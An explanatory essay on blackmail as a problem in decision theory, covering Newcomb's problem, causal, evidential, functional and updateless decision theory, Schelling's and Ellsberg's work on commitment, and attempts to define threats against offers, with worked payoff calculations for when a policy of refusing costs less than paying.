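# Blackmail in decision theory: when refusing a threat is worth its cost

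## The blackmail problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Decision theory studies which choice is rational for someone, given what that person wants and believes. Blackmail is one of its test cases because paying looks best to a victim who has already received a threat, yet his willingness to pay seems to be what made the threat worth sending. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), two researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate the difficulty in *Functional Decision Theory* with a story they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a computer program that will publish it on the internet, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once she starts the program, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours, and the program sends him a letter to tell him so. She wants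 the $1,000 but not the exposure, so she runs the program only if she predicts that he will pay on receiving the letter. In the story, her predictions about him are perfect. The victim receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

A victim who has received the letter saves $999,000 by paying. But a person who would refuse to pay receives no letter, so they lose nothing.

An earlier version of the story appears in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), where the victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of the agent's source code and can work out from it how the agent will behave. She builds a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million, but that stays dormant if the agent wires her $100 million within a day. She is risk-averse and will release the virus only if she is quite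 sure the agent will pay. Paying saves a third of the loss here, compared with nearly all of it in the Mechanical Blackmail, but the puzzle is the same. In both stories someone makes a threat, which is a conditional commitment to harm another person unless that person meets a demand, where carrying it out also leaves the threatener worse off, or at least no better off. The demand, D, is what the victim loses by paying, and the harm, H, is what he loses if she carries out the threat. In the Mechanical Blackmail, D is $1,000 and H is $1,000,000.

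Decision theorists ask only what the victim in such a story should do, given what he cares about. Why blackmail is wrong and what the law ought to do about it are questions for moral philosophers and lawyers, and their answers would not settle whether he should pay. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online essay about problems of this family, likewise says that decision theory concerns what it takes for preferences and choices to be consistent, and that right and wrong belong to other parts of philosophy. The victim may well have done something shameful and deserve exposure, but that affects the calculation only to the extent that he cares about it himself.

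### Expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars, which keeps the sums simple. When the chooser does not know which outcome will follow, the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

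The essay on Newcombology gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 20 percent. A dry walk is worth 10 without the umbrella and 8 with it, because it is a nuisance to carry. A wet walk is worth −5 without the umbrella and 2 with it. Leaving it at home therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. The walker should leave it at home, but if the chance of rain were 23 percent, taking it would have the higher expected utility.

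Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the same 20 percent applies to both options. In many other choices, the probabilities differ between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has treated the result as fixed whatever he does. He needs to compare the probability of passing *if* he studies with the probability of passing *if* he does not. Everyone agrees on this, but they disagree about what "if" means.

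### Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT

Two readings of "if" give two theories, which recommend different choices in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before he arrives, a predictor (someone who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses) has put the million in the opaque box if she expected him to take only that one, and has left it empty if she expected him to take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she has been right 99 percent of the time. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the chooser picks the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Learning that he had taken one box would make him 99 percent sure of the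 million, so one box is worth $990,000 to him and two boxes only $11,000, and he takes one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he picks the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. His choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the opaque box, so the probability that it is full is the same for both acts. Taking both always brings $1,000 more, so he takes both.

The payoffs show why the second argument is hard to shake off. In each column the lower figure is larger by $1,000:

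| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Still, people who take one box end up rich, and most who take two do not. Defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality by offering rational choosers a poorer pair of boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may also hold that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. This position is consistent, though it sounds odd to approve of a disposition and disapprove of the act it leads to. A victim of blackmail faces the same split between the best disposition to have and the best act to choose.

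EDT also has a problem case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that smokers die of cancer more often only because a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. A follower of CDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. A follower of EDT seems bound to abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. Many defenders of EDT deny that their theory has this result, arguing that the smoker can already feel the craving, so the decision adds no evidence. Whether or not that defence succeeds, the example shows how the theories differ. Under EDT, a correlation between an act and a good outcome can count in favour of the act even when the act does not cause the outcome.

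Newcomb's problem works even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, taking one box is better news than taking both as long as she is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she bases her forecast on some representation of the chooser, perhaps a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation, so no signal has to travel back from the choice to the forecast. The Mechanical Blackmail makes its blackmailer perfectly accurate for simplicity, but less accurate versions are easy to imagine, since people do the same thing in a small way when they correctly guess that a friend would give in to pressure.

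### Acts, policies and commitments

An act is what an agent does in its actual situation. A policy is a rule for what the agent would do in each situation it might observe. Soares and Fallenstein define it as a map from observations to actions. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the victim either observes a letter or doesn't, and he has a decision to make only if the letter comes. His policy is therefore either to pay if it comes or to refuse if it comes. Someone who has never received such a letter has neither paid nor refused, but he may still have one of these policies, and the blackmailer wants to know which before she starts the program.

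Soares and Fallenstein accept that choosing the best act given what one has observed often comes to the same thing as choosing the best policy. A walker who looks at the sky and then does what seems best has, in effect, a perfectly good policy about umbrellas. Where the two differ, they claim, agents who choose policies do better, because they can always copy an agent who decides case by case, while the reverse does not hold. The two differ in blackmail by a good predictor, since what the victim would do on seeing the letter affects whether the letter is sent. "Better" here means better over the whole range of situations that might arise, not in each of them. Refusing after the letter arrives is a locally costly act, meaning one that leaves the agent worse off in the situation in which he does it. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the local cost is $999,000.

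A commitment is anything that fixes an agent's action in advance, so that the action no longer depends on what is best at the time. A rich man afraid of blackmail might hand his money to a trustee with irrevocable instructions never to pay for anyone's silence, and make sure people knew about it. The blackmailer's commitment is a program she cannot stop. If she could stop it, she would have a strong reason to do so as the deadline approached, because publication would hurt her as much as him.

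Commitments of this kind are fairly uncontroversial. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of CDT and of EDT would both pay to bind themselves to refuse, provided they could do so early enough. The dispute is about the victim who has no trustee and signed nothing, and so has only his own resolve to hold him to refusing when he opens the envelope. He may still have had a policy of refusing, in the sense that refusing is what he would do.

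### FDT and UDT

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper to propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). In FDT, a decision is the output of a procedure, and a good predictor's forecast depends on what that same procedure would produce, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. A follower of FDT therefore chooses the best output for his decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including predictions. He takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and he smokes in the lesion story because a lesion is not a prediction of anyone's reasoning.

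Updateless decision theory (UDT) is slightly older. Wei Dai set it out in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. In his version, the agent picks the best response to the information it receives without first using that information to revise any probabilities. In the version now given in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses the policy it judges best before making any observations, then follows that policy whatever it observes.

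The two theories are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also selects policies. They leave this out of the paper's formulas to keep the explanation simple, since as far as they can tell it matters only in some problems with several agents.

In the Mechanical Blackmail, a victim who follows CDT or EDT pays, although in Newcomb's problem the follower of EDT, unlike the follower of CDT, leaves the $1,000 behind. A victim who follows FDT refuses, even after receiving the letter. Soares and Fallenstein reach the same answer in the stock-market version for an agent that chooses policies, as a follower of UDT does. The blackmailer can work this out beforehand, so she runs her program against followers of CDT and EDT and leaves the others alone.

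## How a threat is modelled and how it differs from an offer

The victim in Mechanical Blackmail knows what will happen if he refuses, because the blackmailer cannot stop her program. Most people who make threats can still change their minds. The online essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

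### Credibility and commitment

Game theorists analyse a case like this by backward induction. They work out which option is best for the person who chooses last, then treat that choice as settled when they analyse the one before it. Here Alice chooses last. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she will not press it. Bob can predict this, so he keeps his $1,000. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. The same reasoning rules out every threat that the threatener would lose by carrying out, however badly it would hurt the victim. It assumes that Bob knows Alice's payoffs and that she has nothing else at stake, such as her reputation with future victims.

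Some of these threats succeed anyway, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be reporting what it would want to do in any case. Alice, by contrast, does not want to press the button either before or after Bob refuses. On Schelling's account, she still has a reason to bind herself to press it, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Suppose she can rig the button to go off at noon unless the $1,000 has arrived. Bob then has the last choice, between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, so he pays, and Alice has made $1,000 by giving up the option to back down.

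Schelling compares commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about accidents. When two drivers are heading for a collision, the one who can still prevent it after the other no longer can has the last clear chance to avoid the crash. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the second driver realises this, the second has to give way. A commitment puts the victim of a threat in the second driver's position.

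Good commitments are hard to find, however. Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he can show the seller the bet and wait. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party has reason to accept, because otherwise the seller will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet therefore binds the buyer only if the seller can't easily reach the third party.

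Commitments also have to be visible, and the victim may doubt them. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish him. According to InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), Ellsberg's subject was coercion in general, including threats to reveal secrets. He thinks threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational. He lists four ways to overcome this: the threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up something she will forfeit if she backs down, make the victim unsure what her rational choice would be, or appear to be irrational. Actually being irrational also works, and Ellsberg's example is Hitler.

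The last two methods work because the victim does not have to be certain that she will go through with it. Let *p* be the chance that she carries out the threat if he resists. Complying costs him D for sure, and resisting costs him H with probability *p*, so a victim who maximises expected utility pays if

*p* × H > D,

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than D/H. Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that Alice will press the button. In the Mechanical Blackmail, where D is $1,000 and H is $1,000,000, a chance of just over 0.1 percent would be enough. In Soares and Fallenstein's stock-market story the agent has to pay $100 million to avoid a loss of $150 million, so it should pay only if the chance is above two thirds. A bank teller loses almost nothing of his own by handing over the bank's money, so for him a very slight suspicion that the robber is mad enough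 to shoot will do.

A threatener can therefore make up for weak credibility by threatening something worse, up to a point. Schelling says that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Doubling H halves the probability of harm needed to make the victim give in, but this doesn't help the threatener if he thinks she is less than half as likely to carry out the larger threat.

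The test assumes that she will not do the harm if he pays. If there is a chance *q* that she will do it anyway, paying lowers his risk only from *p* to *q*, and he should pay if (*p* − *q*) × H > D. If she is certain to do the harm whether or not he pays, he has no reason to pay. Ellsberg cautions that the payoffs and risks in all such calculations are the victim's own estimates. He concludes that successful blackmail is an art and that logic alone cannot supply the answer.

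### The Baron and the Countess

Schelling and Ellsberg were writing about people, whose commitments are always a little doubtful. A later model removes the doubt in order to see what is left. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented it at a workshop, and Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, wrote it up as he understood it. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who now wants money from her to keep quiet. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100 units of utility. If she pays, 10 units pass from her to him. These are the payoffs, with the Baron's first in each pair:

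| | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

D is 10 and H is 100. Whatever the Countess does, the Baron is 100 better off if he stays silent, so backward induction gives the same answer as it did for Alice. If the Baron waits for the Countess to choose and then does what suits him best, he will never reveal anything, and the Countess will not pay if she knows this.

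In the model, the Baron can instead choose a policy, which Armstrong calls a tactic. With two possible responses to each of her two choices, he has four tactics.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | stay silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | do not pay | −100, −100 |
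| Not-a-word | stay silent | stay silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | stay silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

If the Baron plays anti-blackmail, paying would lead to exposure and the Countess would lose 110, so she refuses and loses nothing. If he plays blabbermouth, she loses 100 by refusing and 110 by paying. If he plays not-a-word, he stays silent either way, so paying would only lose her 10. Refusing is the worse choice only under blackmail, where she loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying. In terms of the earlier formula, blackmail is the only one of the four tactics in which payment lowers the chance of exposure, from certainty to zero. The final column shows that blackmail earns the Baron 10 while the other tactics earn him nothing or less, so he adopts it and the Countess pays.

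This means the Baron never has to reveal the affair. Armstrong points out that the Baron could just as well commit to revealing it, burning down his palace and selling his children into slavery, since he would not have to do any of that either. Schelling's one limit on the size of a threat disappears among perfect decision makers, because they never disbelieve a commitment.

The result depends heavily on that perfection. If the Countess might refuse, the Baron is risking 100 to win 10, so he gains on average from blackmail only if the chance that she pays is above 10/11, about 91 percent. His confidence comes from the model's assumptions about how the two reason about each other.

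### Superior epistemic vantage

To choose well, the Baron must predict the Countess, who is trying to predict him, and this looks as if it could go on for ever. Yudkowsky's model gives him a way to stop. When the Baron considers a tactic, he supposes that the Countess already knows he has adopted it, works out her best reply, and notes what he would get. He does this four times and picks the tactic with the highest payoff. Armstrong lists the conditions under which this works, stated for two agents who run on computer code:

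- The Baron and the Countess have exchanged source code, so each can work out how the other decides.
- Both are rational.
- The Countess can only pay or not pay. She has no tactics that depend on what the Baron does.
- The Baron's tactics do depend on what the Countess does.
- The Countess treats the Baron's tactic as a fixed fact over which she has no influence.
- The Baron knows that she treats it in this way.

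The Baron and the Countess have each read the other's code, so the Baron's advantage, which Yudkowsky calls a "superior epistemic vantage", comes from how he uses what he knows rather than from knowing more. She finds out which tactic he has chosen and makes the best of it, whereas he asks how her choice would change with each tactic he might choose. He would lose this advantage if he took her choice as given. For example, if he assumed that she was bound to refuse, he would see no point in threatening her.

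Armstrong argues that two agents cannot both have this advantage, because at most one of them can be right that the other will simply adapt. Suppose the Countess also worked out how the Baron would respond to each of her possible tactics. His tactic would then depend on hers, so she could not be treating it as fixed. But the Baron's calculation is correct only if she does treat it as fixed. Armstrong admits in a footnote that he has simplified the argument. For instance, the Countess may speculate about what the Baron would do if she were different, provided they both know that her speculation will never affect her decision.

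But a third person can have the advantage over the Baron. The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, tells the Baron he will shoot him for adopting either the blackmail tactic or the blabbermouth tactic. If the Baron takes the Archduke's rule as fixed, he has to choose between the two tactics that leave the Countess alone. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the chooser, who has to take the predictor's rule for filling the opaque box as fixed.

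The Baron can win in this model because the Countess treats his tactic as fixed. The model assumes that she reasons this way and does not establish that a rational victim must. The first reader to comment on Armstrong's post asked what would stop the Countess from having already committed never to give in to blackmail. Another replied that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron has already committed himself, she gains nothing by doing so afterwards, but if he knows that she committed before he made his threat, he has no reason to make it.

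Schelling had come to much the same view. He imagines a culture in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so the first person to make an offer with those words gets his price. But if people have to bargain by letter, two of them may sign incompatible commitments before either has heard from the other, and both lose. For the Baron and the Countess, this is the outcome where each gets −100.

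Potential victims can often move first. Schelling mentions police officers whose traffic tickets are numbered and cannot be erased. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer be talked or frightened out of giving the ticket, so the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in a similar way. But the protection has to be in place before the sender commits to the threat. Schelling warns that after that, it does no good to be out of town or incredulous when the messenger arrives.

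Another commenter on Armstrong's post objected to the focus on who goes first, arguing that an agent's source code settles what it will do whether or not it has announced anything. A Countess whose code makes her refuse therefore needs no separate act of commitment. On this view, the Baron should consider how she is disposed to act, regardless of when she made up her mind.

### Threats, offers and the default

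However the Countess comes to refuse threats, she needs to know what counts as one. Someone who turned down every proposal of the form "do this or I will do that" could never buy anything, because a shopkeeper who wants payment is also making a conditional proposal.

The Countess cannot tell whether a proposal is a threat or an offer just from the payoffs she faces when she receives it. Suppose she has caught a disease that will lower her utility by 100, and a doctor offers to cure it for a fee worth 10. If she pays, she ends up at −10, and if she refuses, she ends up at −100. The Baron gave her the same choice. Yet a policy of refusing people like the doctor would leave her at −100, whereas a policy of refusing people like the Baron might have left her at 0. The two cases differ only in what would have happened if the other party had never approached her.

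Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* distinguishes blackmail from ordinary bargaining using people's notion of a default, which is roughly what happens if everybody does nothing in particular. In blackmail, another agent's decision leaves the victim with two options that are both worse for him than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the available options are better for him than the default. Nesov then questions why the default should matter, since it is no longer possible once the threat has arrived, and the victim knows this. The victim could equally compare his options with any number of other things that won't happen. But if he gives up the comparison with the default, he can no longer tell harm from help, and someone who refrains from blowing up his car seems to be helping him.

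Nesov suggests that the word "blackmail" may describe a feeling. A person concludes, by a process he cannot inspect, that he had better not cooperate, and he experiences this conclusion as the thought that he is being blackmailed. If Nesov is right, the advice not to respond to blackmail is nearly empty, because the hard part is deciding what counts as blackmail, and that is left to unexamined intuition. This worry about the word is reasonable, but the doctor and the Baron do differ in a way that affects how the Countess fares, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

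Philosophers were arguing about the default long before LessWrong existed. In 1969, the year he made Newcomb's problem public, Robert Nozick also published an influential essay called "Coercion". In his account, a conditional proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what one would predict or what morality requires, and that the two can differ. Suppose a slave owner who beats his slave every day tells him that he won't be beaten tomorrow if he does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the owner ought not to beat him at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

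That answer fits the way people talk about coercion and blame, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to adopt a policy of refusing. If the owner would beat the slave tomorrow anyway, a slave known to refuse such proposals is beaten just as often as before and loses his chance of a day's relief.

The law does not supply a baseline either. Blackmail, as Robinson, Cahill and Bartels observe in *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, is the crime of threatening to do something that is often not a crime in itself. The Baron may be legally entitled to tell people about his own affair. If the default were whatever he had a legal right to do, it would include exposure, and his demand for money would count as an offer to sell his silence.

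### Armstrong's definitions

Armstrong hoped to define blackmail without relying on a default, because he wanted a decision theory that could resist blackmail and still negotiate. *Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong 2013) describes an attempt in which one person commits himself to doing X unless another does Y. X is against the first person's interest, he would not do it if he knew that the other would never do Y, and the other would prefer him not to make the commitment. Threatening to publish compromising letters unless the lover pays fits this definition.

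An ordinary sale can also fit the formal definition of blackmail. Armstrong imagines owning an object that is worth £9 to him and more to a buyer, and committing to reject any offer of £10 or less. Turning down £9.50 would be against his interest, he would not do it if he knew the buyer would never go higher, and the buyer would rather he had not made the commitment. Yet most people would call this haggling. If he had paid £500 for the object and the buyer valued it at £1,000, holding out for more would seem reasonable, although the £500 is already spent and does not change the structure.

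One reader, Oscar Cunningham, replied that the two cases are the same problem of how to divide the gains from an agreement. If the owner values the MacGuffin at £9 and the buyer values it at £1,000, a sale creates £991 for them to share. Destroying the letters instead of publishing them creates a gain of 200, because the Baron and the Countess each avoid a loss of 100. The obvious split is for each to keep 100, with no money changing hands. The Baron's demand would give him 110 and leave her with 90. Cunningham advises insisting on a fair share in every such problem, which in the case of the letters means refusing blackmail.

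His solution is elegant, but it needs a division that both sides recognise as the obvious one. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. The MacGuffin has no Schelling point as clear as the one for the letters, so under his proposal we have to decide what is fair instead of what the default is.

Another reader, Richard Kennaway, thought that Armstrong was making the distinction harder than it is. He argued that a threat leaves the victim worse off than if it had never been made, whether the victim yields or refuses, while someone who turns down the MacGuffin is where he was before. Kennaway thought the situation before the negotiation was an objective fact that both sides could agree on. Armstrong answered that a seller's commitment to a high price also leaves the buyer worse off than he would be without it, and that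 people with a long history together rarely agree on what the starting point was. He contrasted "pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" with "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop". The demand is the same in both, but the difference lies in what one takes for granted about the police.

Nesov raised a more basic difficulty in the discussion. If a landslide was already heading for someone's uninsured country house before the negotiation began, the owner's situation was getting worse for reasons unrelated to the other party. The baseline therefore has to be a forecast of what would have happened without the proposal, not a snapshot of the moment before it. This forecast must include the landslide but leave out the threat, and Nesov asked what justifies treating the two differently.

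Armstrong's later post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, accepts that a definition needs a default and sets out the rest of the structure as a sequence of moves. The extorter can leave things at the default or make a threat. If she makes it, the victim can surrender or resist, and if he resists, she can carry the threat out or let it drop. The case is extortion if four conditions hold:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
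- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and worse for her than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The Baron's blackmail meets all four conditions if the default is that he stays silent and receives nothing. The last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining. Negotiators often threaten to walk away, but if they do, the other side usually returns to the default. The seller of the MacGuffin counts as an honest trader if the default is no sale. If the default is a sale at £9.50, his refusal to sell at that price leaves the buyer worse off than the default, and he begins to look like an extorter.

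Armstrong's examples show how easily people disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a dispute over a pay cut, the union's default is the company's long-standing wages, and the management's is a profitable company. Each side can then apply the four conditions correctly and accuse the other of extortion. Armstrong concludes that having a default everyone knows matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. This advice is sensible for a community that can agree on norms in advance, but it does not help a victim whose blackmailer rejects the norm.

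### Asking what would happen to someone unmoved by incentives

A reader of Nesov's post made a more promising suggestion, which was to define the default as what the other party would have done if he had believed that you do not respond to incentives. His demand is a threat if he would not have prepared the harm in that case, and an offer if things would have gone just as badly for you.

The Baron would not threaten a Countess who did not respond to incentives, because he would be risking 100 for no return. The doctor's patient would be ill whether or not she responded to incentives. This also answers Nesov's question about the landslide, which comes down the hill whatever anyone thinks of the house's owner. The reader applied the test to a man who sees a child drowning in a pond and demands $1,000 from a bystander to pull the child out. He is making a threat if he would have rescued the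 child had he believed he could not be paid, but he is offering a service, however repellent, if he cares nothing for the child and would have walked on.

Yudkowsky gave a similar test in the discussion of Armstrong's post on definitions. If publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, he would not bother if the victim simply ignored such threats, so the demand is blackmail even if all he wants is an evening's conversation. Both tests identify the feature that makes refusal worthwhile. Another reader of Nesov's post wrote that he would like the threatener to choose someone else and the trader to choose him. A reputation for being impossible to influence drives both away, so it protects him from threats but also loses him trades.

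One reader objected that the proposal's "agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not a definite kind of agent, since it still has to do something. Nesov made the same point by asking what the unresponsive person does by default. He might always give away $1,000, in which case the man at the pond gets his money. Whether hard bargaining counts as a threat depends on this default, as the MacGuffin example shows. If the buyer never buys anything, the seller keeps his MacGuffin and the buyer is no worse off than before, so the seller is a trader. If the buyer always offers £9.50 and never more, the seller would do better to drop his commitment and accept, so by this test the commitment was a threat.

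Yudkowsky was undecided about such cases. In answering Kennaway, Armstrong had imagined a seller who owns the only thing that can save a civilisation and demands 99.9 percent of everything it has. Yudkowsky thought that if an even split were the natural division, refusing anything worse might well be rational, but he left open whether this would turn out to be the same problem as blackmail. A rule against giving in to threats may therefore need to be paired with a rule about unfair prices, which nobody in these discussions claimed to have.

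Preparation can also be hard to trace to a person. Armstrong describes a photographer who sells pictures of an adulterous couple back to them. If he photographs couples only because they pay, he is a blackmailer, because he would have left alone a couple who would never pay. If the couple happened to walk through a picture he was taking for a newspaper, he can fairly say that he is charging for the loss of a picture. But suppose that no photographer seeks out lovers deliberately, and that those who happen to work where lovers meet stay in business while the others go bankrupt. Each survivor would have taken the same pictures of a couple who never paid, so the test does not count him as a blackmailer, although he would not be in business if couples never paid.

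The reader who proposed the test also saw that a threatener might try to get round it by learning to enjoy the harm. Suppose the Baron trains himself to enjoy scandal, so that exposing the affair gives him pleasure worth 105. If the Countess refuses and he tells everyone, he now ends up at 5 instead of −100, so his threat is believable without a commitment. He would enjoy telling even after she had paid, so she will want him to hand over the letters in exchange for the money. If the letters are his only proof, he will gladly do so, since he gives up something worth 5 to him and receives 10. The transaction now looks exactly like the sale of the MacGuffin. The test classes his demand as an offer, because he would have published the letters whether or not he thought she could be persuaded to pay.

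The same reader answered by applying the test to the moment when the Baron changed himself. By the standards he had before, publication would have cost him 100. He would not have taken that risk if he had expected the Countess to ignore him, so he prepared the harm with her payment in mind. This repairs the test for people who make themselves cruel on purpose, but not for people who were always cruel. A different reader mentioned a madman who enjoys blowing up cars and will spare yours for $10,000. Most people would call this blackmail, but he would blow up your car even if you were someone who never paid, so refusing him in advance would not protect it.

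The repaired test requires the victim to know how the threatener acquired his preferences. The Countess can infer the Baron's present payoffs from how he smiles at the letters, but those payoffs are the same whether he has always loved scandal or began to last winter because she was rich.

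## Why a policy of refusing can lose less than a policy of paying

A rule against paying helps the Countess only if it reduces the number of threats she receives. How large the reduction must be depends on how much she loses by paying and by refusing. We assume for now that a threatener always carries out the threat if she refuses and never harms her if she pays.

Once a threat has arrived, the victim loses D if he pays and H if he refuses, so paying is better whenever D is less than H. Before any threat has arrived, he does not know whether he will lose anything at all. Let *q*(pay) be the chance that he receives a threat if his policy is to pay, and *q*(refuse) the chance that he receives one if his policy is to refuse. A payer expects to lose *q*(pay) × D and a refuser expects to lose *q*(refuse) × H. Refusing is the better policy if

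*q*(refuse) × H < *q*(pay) × D.

If the victim's policy did not affect his chance of being threatened, *q*(refuse) and *q*(pay) would be equal and would cancel out. The second comparison would then have the same result as the first, and he should pay. The case for refusing therefore depends on how much lower *q*(refuse) is than *q*(pay).

Another way to write the condition is *q*(refuse)/*q*(pay) < D/H. Suppose one payer in 50 receives a threat at some point in his life, compared with one refuser in 1,000, so refusing cuts the risk by a factor of 20. If the threats are like the one Alice made to Bob, where D is $1,000 and H is $10,000, a payer loses $20 on average and a refuser loses $10. If they are like the Mechanical Blackmail, where D is also $1,000 but H is $1,000,000, a payer still loses $20 on average but a refuser loses $1,000. For refusing to lose less in that case, it would have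 to cut the risk by a factor of more than 1,000.

Threateners sometimes back down, which makes refusing cheaper. If *p* is the chance that the threatener carries out an unmet threat, refusing is the better policy when

*p* × *q*(refuse) × H < *q*(pay) × D.

Suppose Alice would press her button only half the time. After she has threatened him, Bob expects to lose $5,000 by refusing, so he still does better to pay. But a policy of refusing now loses less than a policy of paying if refusers receive fewer than a fifth as many threats as payers, rather than fewer than a tenth as when she always pressed it. If *p* is below D/H, Bob should refuse even after she threatens him, and a policy of refusing is also better as long as it does not attract extra threats. Under that same condition, the two comparisons conflict only when the threat is credible enough that Bob does better to pay once it is made,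 but refusers receive so many fewer threats than payers that a policy of refusing loses less.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who, unlike the perfect one in the original story, makes mistakes. She has a 0.09 percent chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay, and she still sends a letter to every payer. A refuser now loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a payer still loses $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, although refusing saves him only $100 on average.

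The break-even error rate is D/H, or 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a follower of FDT would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 percent, but this contradicts their own arithmetic, since refusing would then cost $110 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded. They probably meant 0.11 percent, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average.

In the stock-market story, which Soares and Fallenstein call the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, refusing can remain the better policy even if the predictor makes many more errors. They too make the researcher a perfect predictor, but the inequality also applies if she is not. With a demand of $100 million and a harm of $150 million, refusing is the better policy unless she releases the virus against more than two thirds of refusers. If she released it against 60 percent of them, refusers would lose $90 million on average and payers would lose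 $100 million. A crash that did more than $150 million of damage would lower the threshold.

These figures assume that the blackmailer never overlooks a payer. If she misjudges payers as often as refusers, some payers escape the threat, which makes paying a little more attractive, and the break-even error rate becomes D/(D + H).

| Case | D | H | Break-even error rate if she errs only about refusers | Break-even error rate if she errs equally about both |
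|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 40% |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% | 9.1% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.0999% |

The larger the harm is compared with the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for refusing to lose less on average than paying. In the Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, the blackmailer has to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Newcomb's problem uses the same two sums, but taking one box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

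Parfit's Hitchhiker, a third problem with the same sums, helps to explain the difference. A traveller stranded in the desert without money meets a driver who will take him to town only if the driver believes he will pay $1,000 on arrival. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, counts being left behind as a loss of $1,000,000 and supposes that the driver judges such promises correctly 70 percent of the time. Travellers who would pay lose $300,700 on average, and travellers who would break their promise lose $700,000. Being someone who pays would still be worthwhile if the driver were right only 51 percent of the time.

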